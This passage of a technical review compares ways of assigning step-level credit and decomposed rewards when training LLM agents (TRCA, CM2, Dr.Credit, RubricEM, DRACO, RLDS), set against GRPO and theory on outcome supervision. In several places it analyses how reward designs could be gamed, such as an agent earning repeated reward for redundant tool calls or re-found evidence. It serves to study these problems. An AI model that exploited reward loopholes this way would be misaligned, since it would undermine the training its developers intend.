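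This wasn't the best policy even under the faulty reward. After 200 training steps, the same run had produced presentations with an average quality of 0.724, which would receive about twice the reward. But the display tool was safe, whereas training subtracted 1 point for a failed call and 2 for unreadable output. Kumar and Arunachalam also used only two rollouts per group, so GRPO gave the better one +1 and the other −1 even if their rewards differed by only 0.01. They name this as a cause, along with the bonus and the lack of any penalty for drifting from the original model.

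Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use larger fixed rewards in *SpeechGym* to train voice agents for customer service. Each successful tool call adds 0.1, each failed call subtracts 0.1, and an outcome reward of 0 or 1 is added at the end. The tool-call rewards were meant to distinguish between rollouts that all failed, and they raised the share of groups that produced any gradient from 16% with the outcome reward alone to 99.6%.

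Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards are not potential-based. An agent that looked up the same customer ten times would receive about as much reward as one that completed the task, because the reward depends on whether a call works, not whether it adds anything. A telescoping reward would credit the lookup at most once.

Their agent showed little sign of exploiting this. On a separate voice benchmark, its success rate rose from 24% to 53%, while the average number of turns fell from 26 to 24 and the number of tokens fell by 5%. The number of turns is an imperfect check because the agent can make several calls before it speaks. The drop in tokens is better evidence that it didn't make many wasted calls. But the comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the step rewards.

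### Paying less for what the agent has already found

*TRCA* includes both a reward that an agent can earn repeatedly and one that it can't. Before training, a language model writes a list of criteria for each type of task. Some describe evidence that a step might reveal, such as the location of a needed object, some describe actions the task requires, and others describe invalid actions. During training, the environment's feedback determines which criteria a step meets, so *TRCA* needs no judge.

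The first reward, called foundational, credits a step for every useful criterion it meets and penalizes invalid actions. The second, called breakthrough, credits a step only for useful criteria that no earlier step in the rollout has met. The breakthrough reward is the change in a potential that counts the criteria met so far. By default, a step's reward is 20% foundational and 80% breakthrough. The first step to meet a criterion therefore gets its full value $q$, and each repetition gets $0.2q$, so five repetitions get as much in total as meeting one new criterion of equal value.

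Unlike ProCredit's measure of progress, this count never goes down. If an agent cools an apple and then heats it again, it keeps the reward for cooling. TRCA also compares a step's return with those of other steps in similar situations, such as the same page of a shop, and standardises the returns within each set. This is fairer than matching steps by position, but the theorem doesn't cover this operation either.

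TRCA should help most when success is rare. In an early sample from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% of rollouts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no successful rollout, yet 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts carried useful information. After training with TRCA, the model completed 92.0% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 77.9% for GRPO. The strongest competing method, which assigns credit through a graph of the states in the rollouts, reached 91.7%, so the criteria added little there. On WebShop, TRCA beat that method by 2.9 points with the 1.5B model and 3.5 points with a 7B model.

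Using the breakthrough reward alone lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%. This version removes both the repeated rewards and the penalty for invalid actions, which exists only in the foundational reward, so either change could explain the drop.

### Checklist items with prerequisites

CM2 (Zhang et al.) gives each exchange with the user its own checklist, which GPT-5 writes from an existing recording of the task for about $0.10 per recording. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a weight, a description of what counts as a pass, and sometimes prerequisites. For example, one item, which depends on an earlier one, is whether the agent offered cheaper vans after finding that the first choice exceeded the budget.

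A judge checks the list after every step. Step $s$ earns the reward for item $c$ if the step changes the item from unmet to met and all the prerequisites were met before the step:

$$r_{s,c} = \mathbf{1}[\text{prerequisites met before } s]\;\mathbf{1}[c \text{ unmet before } s]\;\mathbf{1}[c \text{ met after } s]$$

Taken literally, this formula penalises efficiency. If one tool call satisfies an item and its prerequisite together, the dependent item gets no reward, because its prerequisite was not met before the step. It can't get any later either, because it is already met. The formula also has no negative reward for undoing an item. Zhang and colleagues assume that each item changes only once, but if an agent undid an item and then satisfied it again, the formula would reward that item twice.

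Meeting an item often takes several steps, so in their step-level version Zhang and colleagues extend the reward back to every earlier step at which the item's prerequisites were met but the item itself was not. They call this backfilling. Suppose the email item depends on the booking item, and the agent books at step 2, looks up the address at step 3, drafts the email at step 4 and sends it at step 5. The email item is met only at step 5, but steps 3, 4 and 5 all receive its reward, as would an irrelevant weather check between them.

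The advantage for each item is the backfilled reward minus the share of rollouts in the group that met the item, divided by a normalising term. A step's advantage is the weighted average over the items open at that step. In the original flight group, suppose the booking item depends on the search item and the email item on the booking item. With equal weights and the standard deviation as the normalising term, rollout A gets these values:

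| Step of A | With prerequisites | Without prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +0.58 | +0.33 |
| Booking | +1.00 | +0.21 |
| Email | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With prerequisites, the values match the three separate advantages that GDPO computes for A, but each one goes to the right step. Without them, all three items are open from the start, so the search is partly penalized for the wrong email. The quality of the credit therefore depends on how well GPT-5 identified the prerequisites.

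An item that stays open counts against every later step. D never finds the right flight, so all three of its steps get −1.73. C exceeds the budget at the booking step, and its email step gets −1.00 for failing to fix that, regardless of the email's content. Zhang and colleagues tested this step-level version but kept coarse assignment.

### New evidence for each criterion

A research agent searches the web, reads pages and writes a report. No program can check its progress halfway through, and a judge has no report to grade until the last step. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the evidence the agent has gathered, using the same criteria later used to grade the report.

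For each criterion, Dr.Credit keeps a history of the supporting points the rollout has found. When the agent opens a page, a judge compares the page's content with this history. It gives 0 if the page adds nothing new for that criterion, 0.2 for partial new support, and 0.5 for valuable new evidence. Dr.Credit then adds the new points to the history. The step's credit is the sum of its scores over all criteria, with a maximum of 1.

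If a search returned a page that the agent later opened, the search receives that page's credit as well. If the agent never opened a result, a separate judge reads its snippet and gives the search 0.1 for each criterion the snippet supports. The total for a search can also be at most 1.

Suppose a search returns three pages. Opening the first earns 0.7 because it gives valuable evidence for one criterion and partial support for another. Opening the second earns 0.2 because it repeats the evidence for the first criterion and adds only a little for the other. The agent doesn't open the third page, but its snippet supports one more criterion, which is worth 0.1. The search gets 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0, more than either visit.

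Dr.Credit uses the agent's history as the "before" score, so opening a second page with the same facts earns no credit. But the credits don't telescope to the final score minus the initial one, because Dr.Credit counts evidence from a page twice, once for the visit and once for the search that found it. Snippet credit also ignores the history, so a snippet can earn credit for facts the agent already has.

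Zhu and colleagues standardise the credits over all the research steps in a group and add the result to GRPO's outcome advantage. Only the outcome advantage applies to the step that writes the report. After standardisation, a step that finds less than average has a negative process advantage even if it finds something. This is probably one reason the agent learned to take fewer steps, going from 13.2 per rollout at the start of training to 7.8 at the end.

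### Testing the parts of Dr.Credit

Removing the history lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 3.0 points. Zhu and colleagues also rescored fixed sets of rollouts with and without the history. Where the judge had found valuable evidence without the history, adding the history reduced the judge's score to zero in 12.0% of cases for the Dr.Credit agent and 20.9% for an agent trained with GRPO. In these cases the agent had repeated an earlier find, which it could be rewarded for again if the judge didn't see the history.

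The tests of search credit used four benchmarks:

| Credit given to research steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Visits only | 59.7 |
| Visits, and searches that found the visited pages | 60.4 |
| Visits, searches and snippets | 61.7 |
| All of these, plus discounted credit from later steps | 59.9 |

Passing credit from pages to searches added 0.7 points, though the score fell on one of the four benchmarks. Snippets added another 1.3 points. These differences are small enough that repeated training runs might change their order. Removing the outcome advantage from the research steps lowered the score by 2.3 points on three of the benchmarks, so evidence credit doesn't fully replace the final grade.

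In the last row, each step gets its own process advantage plus those of later steps, discounted by 0.95 per step. This lowered the scores on all four benchmarks. ProCredit also did worse with a discount of 0.95, but it did best when each step got full credit for later progress. Dr.Credit did best when steps got no such credit except through the link from a page to its search.

The order of operations may explain this. ProCredit adds up raw progress and then subtracts an average. Dr.Credit's discounted version standardises first and then adds, so ordinary steps contribute negative numbers. If a productive visit has an advantage of +1 and three later steps have −0.8 each, the visit's discounted total is −1.17.

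### Scoring whole stages

*RubricEM* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also trains research agents, but it scores the quality of each stage of the work instead of the evidence each step adds. The agent first learns from examples to divide its work into four labelled stages: planning, research, review and answering. A judge compares several rollouts of the same question, writes criteria for every stage and scores each stage from 0 to 1.

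The return of stage $k$ is its own score plus a weighted share of later ones:

$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{k,j} R_j$$

RubricEM standardises these returns separately for each stage, so it compares plans only with other plans and answers only with other answers. It then gives all the tokens in a stage the same advantage. But all the searches in the research stage therefore share one advantage, so a wasted search gets as much credit as the one that found the key source.

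Scoring by stage needs far fewer judgements. RubricEM makes one call per question to write the criteria and one per rollout to score all four stages, while Dr.Credit averages 29 judging tasks per rollout for its process credit alone.

A stage's credit also depends heavily on the weights $\lambda_{k,j}$. Suppose one rollout scores 0.9 for its plan and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 for the later stages, while another scores 0.5 for its plan and then 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. If later stages count in full, the returns for the two plans are 2.4 and 2.7, so training favours the worse plan. With weights of 0.2, the returns are 1.20 and 0.94, so training favours the better plan. Li and colleagues include later scores so that a plan gets credit for the work it makes possible, but those scores can be low either because the plan led to poor research or because the agent failed to carry out a good plan, and the sum treats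 both cases the same.

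## How training on decomposed feedback compares with training on the outcome alone

Almost every method described so far beat GRPO in its own experiments, but most of those experiments changed several things at once. These changes may include adding information from a judge that the outcome reward doesn't contain, using more evaluation criteria, and assigning the training signal to individual steps instead of the whole rollout. Any one of these could raise a score on its own.

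In the flight task, suppose training starts from an all-or-nothing reward based on three automatic checks. Rewarding the fraction of checks passed changes only the criteria. Having a judge read the whole rollout adds new information. Moving A's penalty from the whole rollout to its email changes only the assignment. The comparisons in this section mix these changes as follows:

| Comparison | New information | More criteria | Finer assignment |
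|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO's fixed rubric against the outcome reward | yes | yes | no |
| DRACO with and without step credit | step citations | no | yes |
| Dr.Credit against GRPO | yes | no | yes |
| RLDS against GRPO | self-grades and retries | yes | yes |
| CM2 at three levels of assignment | no | no | yes |

ProCredit's experiments on AppWorld, where a program does the grading, nearly separated the effect of finer grading criteria from that of finer credit assignment. Adding the fraction of tests passed to the rollout's reward didn't reliably help, whereas the step-level term raised scores at all three model sizes, so finer assignment mattered more than finer criteria in this setting.

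### DRACO against AppWorld's own tests

Gandhi and colleagues trained one 27-billion-parameter model in several ways, each for 100 steps on the same 90 AppWorld tasks. The outcome reward depended on whether a rollout passed AppWorld's unit tests, and the rubric versions never used those tests. The trained models attempted 168 ordinary AppWorld tasks, 417 harder ones that include unfamiliar apps, and 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark not used in training. Each model attempted every task three times at each of its last three checkpoints.

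The table gives the average success rate and, for AppWorld, the percentage of tasks solved in all three attempts:

| Training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, all three | Harder, average | Harder, all three | Banking, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 31.7 | 15.8 |
| Outcome reward | 80.0 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 40.4 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 45.6 | 19.4 |
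| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 41.9 | 18.7 |
| Changing rubrics | 82.1 | 66.3 | 59.3 | 42.5 | 19.7 |
| Changing rubrics, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| DRACO with the model as its own judge | 81.1 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 36.9 | 21.1 |

DRACO scored 5.3 points higher than training on the outcome reward alone on the ordinary tasks, and 1.6 points higher on the harder ones. The fixed rubric did about as well as the real tests, which is encouraging for tasks that have no tests.

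On the ordinary tasks, neither of DRACO's two components helped much alone. Adding step credit to the fixed rubric gained 0.8 points, and replacing the fixed rubric with changing ones gained 1.0 points without step credit. Together they gained 4.2 points. Gandhi and colleagues explain that step credit needs criteria specific enough to point to particular steps, and that a rubric shared by 90 tasks has few of them. Adding step credit to changing rubrics helped most on tasks of medium difficulty, where it gained 7.2 points.

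Results on the harder tasks were more mixed. Adding step credit to the fixed rubric lowered the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 3.7 points, from 45.6% to 41.9%, but adding it to changing rubrics raised the share by 1.4 points. The simplest version, a fixed rubric without step credit, beat DRACO on this measure. It also completed more scenarios (42.4% against DRACO's 40.7%). A scenario is a set of related tasks and counts as complete only if the agent solves all of them.

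Step credit may have hurt here because it put extra weight on the tokens of short steps, rather than because of bad citations. Late in training, the fixed rubric rarely distinguished between steps, and in such rollouts DRACO's rule can still divide credit equally among steps instead of tokens. Each token in a short step then gets more weight than one in a long step, which could explain much of the late difference between the two fixed-rubric runs.

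It could also be chance. Gandhi and colleagues trained each version once, and their repeated attempts measure only how much a finished model's results vary. Two other results suggest how much training runs can vary. A run with random rewards, which contained no information about success, reached 74.0% on the ordinary tasks, 4.6 points above the untrained model. *DAPO*'s three training runs on the same benchmark, with a much smaller model, also differed by several points. Given this variation, DRACO's 15.9-point gain over the untrained model is convincing, its 5.3-point gain over the outcome reward is suggestive, and differences of a point or two between rubric versions mean little.

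Training mostly made the model more reliable. DRACO raised the share of ordinary tasks solved in all three attempts by 25.2 percentage points, but the share solved at least once by only 3.9, because the untrained model could already solve most of these tasks some of the time. Training also cut the average number of steps from 18.7 to 14.7.

### How much the judge contributes

GPT-5.4 was the judge in these runs, while the outcome-reward run had no help from a stronger model. DRACO's lead could therefore come partly from GPT-5.4's knowledge of how to do the tasks well, which reaches the agent through the criteria and verdicts.

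The self-judging version, in which the 27B model did all the judging itself, tests this. Its success rate on the ordinary tasks was 81.1%, only 1.1 points above training on the outcome reward, so most of DRACO's 5.3-point lead disappeared. On the harder tasks, it was also 1.1 points ahead on average, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts was 3.5 points lower. It had the best result of any version on the banking tasks, though it led DRACO there by less than one task.

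Training a model on its own verdicts can roughly match training it on real tests, at least on this benchmark. That is useful, but it doesn't show that decomposed feedback teaches more than the outcome alone. It is also unclear whether step credit helps when the judge is weak, because none of the self-judging runs used uniform credit for comparison.

Gandhi and colleagues also trained an older 32-billion-parameter model, which improved from 35.7% to 62.9% on the ordinary tasks and reached 34.0% on the harder ones. They compare this with the published result for SALT, which starts from the real outcome and uses a graph of the rollouts to divide the credit among steps. SALT scored higher on both the ordinary tasks (66.2%) and the harder ones (36.8%). Assigning credit to individual steps therefore doesn't require decomposed feedback, and where a reliable test exists, dividing its result among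 the steps may work at least as well.

### Dr.Credit and GRPO with the same rubric

Dr.Credit's comparison is better controlled in one respect. Zhu and colleagues gave their GRPO baseline the same starting model, training data, training budget and outcome reward as Dr.Credit. The outcome reward was already a weighted rubric score for the final report, so both agents trained on the same criteria. The only difference was that Dr.Credit also gave credit for the evidence found at each research step.

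| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Dr.Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.6 |
| ResearchQA | 69.2 | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepResearchBench | 40.3 | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| ResearchRubrics | 40.9 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| Average | 52.4 | 58.2 | 61.7 |

GRPO raised the average score by 5.8 points, and evidence credit raised it by another 3.5. The gain from evidence credit was between 2.9 and 4.4 points on each of the four benchmarks, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one test set. It could still be due to a lucky training run, because all four scores come from the same trained agent.

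Dr.Credit also performed better than GRPO when the research steps received only evidence credit and the outcome reward applied only to the final report. On three of the benchmarks, this version scored 2.3 points below the full method, while GRPO scored 3.5 points below it. Training the searching and reading steps on evidence credit alone therefore worked better than training them on the outcome reward alone, by 1.2 points, and using both signals worked best.

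The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment. A judge reads every page the agent opens to produce evidence credit, while GRPO's judge never sees most of that material. A fairer test would add each rollout's total evidence credit to its outcome reward in GRPO, which would provide the same information as a single number. If Dr.Credit still did better, the advantage would have to come from which steps received the credit. Zhu and colleagues' ablations compare ways of assigning evidence credit to steps, but they don't include this test.

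There is some evidence that the agent trained with Dr.Credit learned to research more efficiently. Its reports scored 67.69 on DeepRubric with a limit of eight research steps, while GRPO's best score at any limit was 66.41, at twelve steps. Dr.Credit's agent also gathered 47% more evidence per step over eight steps. This finding is less persuasive because Zhu and colleagues' measure of evidence closely resembles the training reward, so an agent trained on that reward should do well on it. GRPO's agent also gathered slightly more evidence in total by the twelfth step.

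Dr.Credit's shorter rollouts saved more time than the extra judging added. Dr.Credit had used more total training time than GRPO until step 34, but over all 200 steps it took 11.2 hours less, or about 15%. It passed GRPO's final validation score by step 120.

### RLDS on four benchmarks

RLDS grades each rollout on a fixed list of subtasks and centres each subtask's advantage on a pivot step. Terzolo and colleagues compared it with GRPO on four tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The gains below are relative to GRPO's best validation reward:

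| Task | Step limit | Gain over GRPO | Seconds per training step, GRPO | Seconds per training step, RLDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 30 | +26.7% ± 4.8% | 294 | 262 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 10 | +11.7% ± 3.8% | 50 | 119 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | 5 | +1.9% ± 5.1% | 70 | 157 |
| DeepResearch (research reports) | 10 | +0.7% ± 1.7% | 163 | 268 |

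The absolute gain was 11.5 points on ScienceWorld (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 13.3) and 9.8 points on FrozenLake (7.0 to 12.8). The percentage gains imply that GRPO scored about 43 on ScienceWorld and 84 on FrozenLake. On HotpotQA and DeepResearch, the differences are too small to distinguish from zero.

Terzolo and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the validation tasks, so the intervals reflect only the uncertainty about how well these two particular models perform. Another pair of training runs could differ by more. Each result also comes from the best of about 30 to 40 checkpoints on the same validation set, which inflates both methods' scores.

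RLDS takes more than twice as long per training step on FrozenLake and HotpotQA, because the model also has to grade, reflect and retry. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, so GRPO had less computing time on FrozenLake (4.3 hours against 10.3). With equal time, it might have closed some of the gap. This objection doesn't apply to ScienceWorld, where RLDS was about 11% faster. GRPO generated ten full rollouts per task there, while RLDS generated six and then up to three retries. The retries began partway through and took 22% as long to generate as the six originals.

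### What decomposition itself adds

Besides assigning advantages differently from GRPO, RLDS retries failed rollouts and directly trains the model to write useful reflections and to reproduce successful retries without the advice that led to them. These additions could help even if every rollout still had a single advantage.

Terzolo and colleagues therefore trained a second baseline with the same retries and additional training as RLDS, but with ordinary GRPO advantages. The difference between this baseline and RLDS is the best measure of what subtask advantages and pivots add. However, they show the baseline's results only as a curve in a plot, and every numerical gain they report is relative to plain GRPO. The 11.5-point gain on ScienceWorld thus includes the effects of the retries and additional training as well as those of subtask advantages and pivots.

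Decomposition may have played only a small part on FrozenLake. Failed attempts receive no reward there, so RLDS has nothing to divide among their subtasks and can't credit the parts that went well. Giving such credit is the main purpose of separate advantages.

Retries, however, should be very useful in this game, because the grid uses the letters A to D for the agent, the goal, holes and safe tiles, and the instructions don't say which is which. An agent that steps on a C and falls into a hole can write down what C means and try again with that note in its prompt. Recognising holes improved more between failed attempts and retries than any other subtask, by nearly 1.8 grades out of 5. That fits an explanation based on retries, although the pivots may also have helped by directing the penalty to the fatal move.

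### Three diagnostics for decomposition

Terzolo and colleagues offer indirect evidence from three measurements taken during training. Each is meant to show whether one stage of the method has any usable input.

*Sign disagreement* is how often a rollout has a positive advantage on one subtask and a negative one on another. In the flight group, this happens in A and C, so the rate is 50%. Unlike RLDS, GRPO has to give each such rollout a single sign. The rate stayed high on ScienceWorld and was low on HotpotQA and DeepResearch.

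*Correlation with GRPO* compares each rollout's weighted sum of subtask advantages with the advantage GRPO would give it. Terzolo and colleagues take a correlation near 1 as a sign that the decomposition is redundant at the level of whole rollouts, and one near 0.6 as a sign that it changes which rollouts matter most.

This correlation depends more on the weights than on the subtasks. With equal weights, the subtask advantages in a group always add up to a multiple of GRPO's, so the correlation within the group is exactly 1, even for A and C. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the flight, price and email, it is still 0.98. It can also be lower across a whole batch, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation and RLDS uses one for the entire batch. RLDS may still help when the correlation is high, because it can move credit between steps.

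*Token-level spread* is the standard deviation of the advantages within a rollout, which is zero in GRPO. A single pivot is enough to raise it above zero, because the kernel gives more credit to nearby steps than to distant ones, although Terzolo and colleagues state that the subtasks must have different pivots and different advantages. A spread above zero therefore shows that credit is uneven, but not that the subtasks caused it.

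Sign disagreement is thus the most informative of the three, and the tasks with more of it had larger gains. This is encouraging, but there are only four tasks, and they differ in many other ways. For example, ScienceWorld also has the longest rollouts and gives partial credit, both of which make it a good setting for retries.

RLDS redistributes a fixed reward according to the agent's own grades and gained almost nothing on research reports, while Dr.Credit gained 3.5 points on research tasks with a judge's added assessment of each page. This is only weak evidence that new information matters more than redistribution in research, because the experiments used different models, tools and rubrics.

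### CM2's case for coarse assignment

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of credit assignment. They kept the checklists and judge the same and computed advantages per rollout, per exchange with the user, or per step within an exchange.

Early in training, validation reward rose fastest with step-level advantages, followed by exchange-level and then rollout-level advantages. The order later reversed, as the finer versions collapsed sooner and more severely while the rollout-level version kept improving. Zhang and colleagues show these results as reward curves and don't give figures for the differences. They base their advice to use many criteria but assign the reward sparsely on these curves.

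They attribute the collapse to noise. A language model with 3 billion active parameters simulated the tools and judged the checklists, so some tool results and verdicts were bound to be wrong. Suppose a checklist has 20 equally weighted items, and half of the group's rollouts meet each one. A wrong verdict on one item changes the whole rollout's reward by 0.05. But if a step has only that item open, the same error can change its advantage from +0.5 to −0.5.

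This would also explain why finer assignment did better at first. Coarse assignment is also noisy, because each step's credit depends on everything else in the rollout. Finer assignment removes much of this noise but makes each wrong verdict more harmful. Early on, when the agent makes many obvious mistakes, the reduction in noise may outweigh the added harm. Once most of the agent's steps are sound, the judge's errors account for a larger share of the remaining differences in credit.

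Zhang and colleagues add that normalising within a group can amplify the noise. However, their listed training settings replace the standard deviation in the denominator with 1. If the same settings applied to this comparison, division could not have inflated small differences in reward.

The collapse may instead have come from CM2's particular step-level rule. Under that rule, an item that the agent never meets counts against every step at which it was open, so a good email can be penalised because an earlier booking went over budget. ProCredit also assigns credit to steps, but its scores come from programs, and it improved on GRPO without a similar collapse. DRACO's scores come from a judge, but a much stronger one than CM2's, and its rule never changes the sign of a rollout's advantage. These cases suggest that the advice to assign rewards sparsely applies mainly when verdicts are noisy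 and the credit rule is sensitive to them. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect finer assignment to become practical with better judges.

The other half of their advice, to use many criteria, has less direct support. The final version of CM2 scored 8 to 12 points higher than supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate recorded solutions) on three tool-use benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 26.8%, compared with 18.4% for imitation on the same data. But these results compare reinforcement learning with imitation. The paper reports no comparison with the same model trained on a single verdict per task, which would be needed to measure the value of a long checklist.

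### Why outcome data might be enough

The experiments test particular algorithms, so they can't show how much an ideal learner could learn from outcomes alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from total rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from a reward at every step, meaning that the extra data grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps.

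Their setting is offline. The learner has a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, each with $H$ steps and one total reward $R$. It looks for a reward function $r$ that assigns each step a reward, such that the step rewards add up to the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$ of trajectory $\tau$. This loss is nearly the same as the one ARCO uses to make its step scores sum to the outcome. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then train on the estimates $\hat r$.

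The question is whether the estimates still work for a policy that behaves differently from the one that collected the data. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimated one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

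$|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action, divided by how often this happens in the data.

The result is surprising because $C$ depends on how often the data contain each individual choice, not each whole trajectory. Suppose an agent makes 30 choices between two actions, the data come from random choices, and the new policy always picks the first action. The new policy's trajectory appears in the data about once in a billion attempts. But if the state records only which step the agent is at, each of the policy's individual choices appears half the time, so $C$ is just 2. Earlier analyses of learning from total rewards often depended on the ratio for whole trajectories, which grows exponentially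 with length. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for individual choices is enough.

### How step errors are kept from adding up

Errors in step credit can cancel. An estimate might give the search 0.2 too much credit and the booking 0.2 too little, and the totals would still be right. But the totals might be wrong for a new policy that combines actions differently.

The proof relies on states that many trajectories pass through. Suppose agents reach the same state by several routes, and the same range of continuations follows each route. If the estimates' accumulated error up to that state differed between routes, the error afterwards couldn't cancel it for all of them. Estimates that fit the totals must therefore have nearly the same accumulated error on every common route to that state. They will then add up to nearly the right total for a new policy that joins a familiar beginning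 to a familiar ending.

So the theorem guarantees accurate totals for whole policies, but not accurate rewards for individual steps. An estimate could keep giving the search too much reward and the booking too little, as long as the two always occur together. Accurate totals are enough to choose a good policy, but not to explain which step deserves credit.

Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the likely cause is the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the data. GRPO has such a weakness because it does not estimate a separate reward for each step. If they are right, decomposed feedback could help by making up for this weakness, and a better algorithm might gain as much from the outcome alone.

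### Progress as a reward, and expected success as a reward

Jia and colleagues also study how to reward steps when the learner can run extra rollouts from the middle of a task. Many methods use such rollouts to estimate the Q-value, which is the result a reference policy is expected to achieve after a given action. Each step can be rewarded with the Q-value itself or with the reference policy's advantage, which is the Q-value minus the expected result before the action. They prove that rewarding the advantage preserves the best policy for any choice of reference policy, whereas rewarding the Q-value may not.

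Adding up the reference policy's Q-values across steps can favour a worse route if its Q-values are high for more of the steps. Suppose one route always ends with a reward of 0.6. Another ends with a reward of 1 if the agent makes the right final choice, but the reference policy makes that choice only 10% of the time. Over three steps, the first route has Q-values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.8. The second, with the right final choice, has 0.1, 0.1 and 1, which add up to only 1.2 despite the higher final reward.

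If the reference policy starts down each route half the time, its expected reward at the beginning is 0.35. The advantages add up to 0.25 for the first route and 0.65 for the second, which is each route's final reward minus 0.35. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. This supports methods that reward changes in progress over those that reward how promising the state looks at each step.

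### Where the assumptions fail for language agents

The equivalence between outcome and process supervision depends on three main assumptions. The total reward must be the sum of step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action. The true reward function must be among the candidates. The data must cover the states and actions of the policies being considered.

Coverage is the hardest condition for language models to satisfy because their state is normally the entire text so far, so two rollouts that begin differently never reach the same state. In the example with 30 choices, the last state would contain all the earlier choices, and $C$ would rise from 2 to about a billion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss models that treat each token as an action. Their bound is more useful when different histories lead to the same state, as in robotics.

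An agent's environment sometimes returns to the same state, such as the same booking in the same database. A reward model that recognised the repeated state could share information between rollouts. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that theorists can relax coverage conditions of this kind by testing them only against the functions the learner considers. That might make the theory less pessimistic about language agents, depending on how well the reward model generalises.

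The results above also apply to fixed data, while GRPO trains on rollouts that the agent generates as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to that case with an algorithm that learns from total rewards alone. But it also identifies a fundamental separation between outcome and per-step feedback, so the equivalence doesn't fully carry over.

Even where the equivalence holds, learning from outcomes alone takes more data. Ren and Xie prove that when each step can earn up to 1, the number of trajectories needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. They give an algorithm that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, and show that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With a reward for every step, the number grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the length of a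 task therefore multiplies the data needed by 16 with outcome rewards, compared with 8 with step rewards. The extra factor comes purely from compressing the step rewards into one number, since it remains even when the agent has only two actions and their effects are predictable.

### When success requires every step

Many agent tasks don't have additive rewards. With an all-or-nothing grade, the reward is the product of the step results, so a single failed step makes it zero. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such outcomes can require a number of trajectories proportional to $2^H$, even with good coverage of individual steps.

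In the example with two actions and 30 steps, if one action is right at each step, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a billion attempts. Every other trajectory gets zero reward, whether it contains one mistake or thirty, so these failures provide almost no information about which choices were right.

Whether the agent succeeded depends on everything it did. The additive theory could treat the grade as a reward for the last step alone only if the last state recorded the whole history, and the coverage ratio would then be exponential again.

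Component scores can reduce this problem considerably. If the 30 steps were divided among ten criteria, three to each, random behaviour would meet any given criterion one time in eight. The learner could then work on each criterion separately, provided the scores were accurate and the steps belonging to each criterion were known. This extends Ren and Xie's reasoning beyond what they prove.

LLM agents rarely start from random behaviour, so the worst case is less relevant to some of the experiments than to others. An agent that gets each of 15 steps right 97.5% of the time completes about 68% of its tasks, close to the 69.4% of Gandhi and colleagues' untrained model. Successes and failures are both common at that level, so outcomes are quite informative. At 80% per step over 30 steps, only about one attempt in 800 succeeds, and outcome-only training has almost nothing to learn from. The theory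 therefore predicts that decomposed feedback should help most when complete successes are rare. ProCredit's gains on the ordinary AppWorld tasks fit that prediction, since they shrank as the models became more capable.

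## Whether credit reaches the right steps and whether the parts add up to the whole

Component scores can help when complete successes are rare, but only if the credit for each component reaches the steps that affected it and passing the components amounts to doing the task.

Suppose the flight agent misreads a budget of $300 as $800 during its search, then books a $700 flight. The price criterion fails at the booking, so a judge may well cite that step, although the booking fit the budget the agent had noted. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes such delayed consequences as a general difficulty in diagnosing agents.

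### Why better results don't show that credit is in the right place

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that DRACO's higher success rates don't establish that credit reaches the right steps, because a model can improve even when credit goes to the wrong steps and can fail to improve when it goes to the right ones.

In the flight group, training can still move the model towards correct emails when credit is misplaced. Suppose DRACO's judge mixes up two of rollout A's steps, citing the email for the passed price criterion and the booking for the failed email criterion. A's wrong email then gets +0.67 and its affordable booking gets 0. But the group's three wrong emails, including A's, still average −0.45, the same as under GRPO, while B's correct email gets +1.34.

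Very bad credit placement causes harm, as the random token weights in *Rubrics to Tokens* did, but that doesn't show how accurate placement has to be. Testing the accuracy of a judge's citations requires comparing the steps it blames with the steps that caused the failure.

### Can models find the decisive step?

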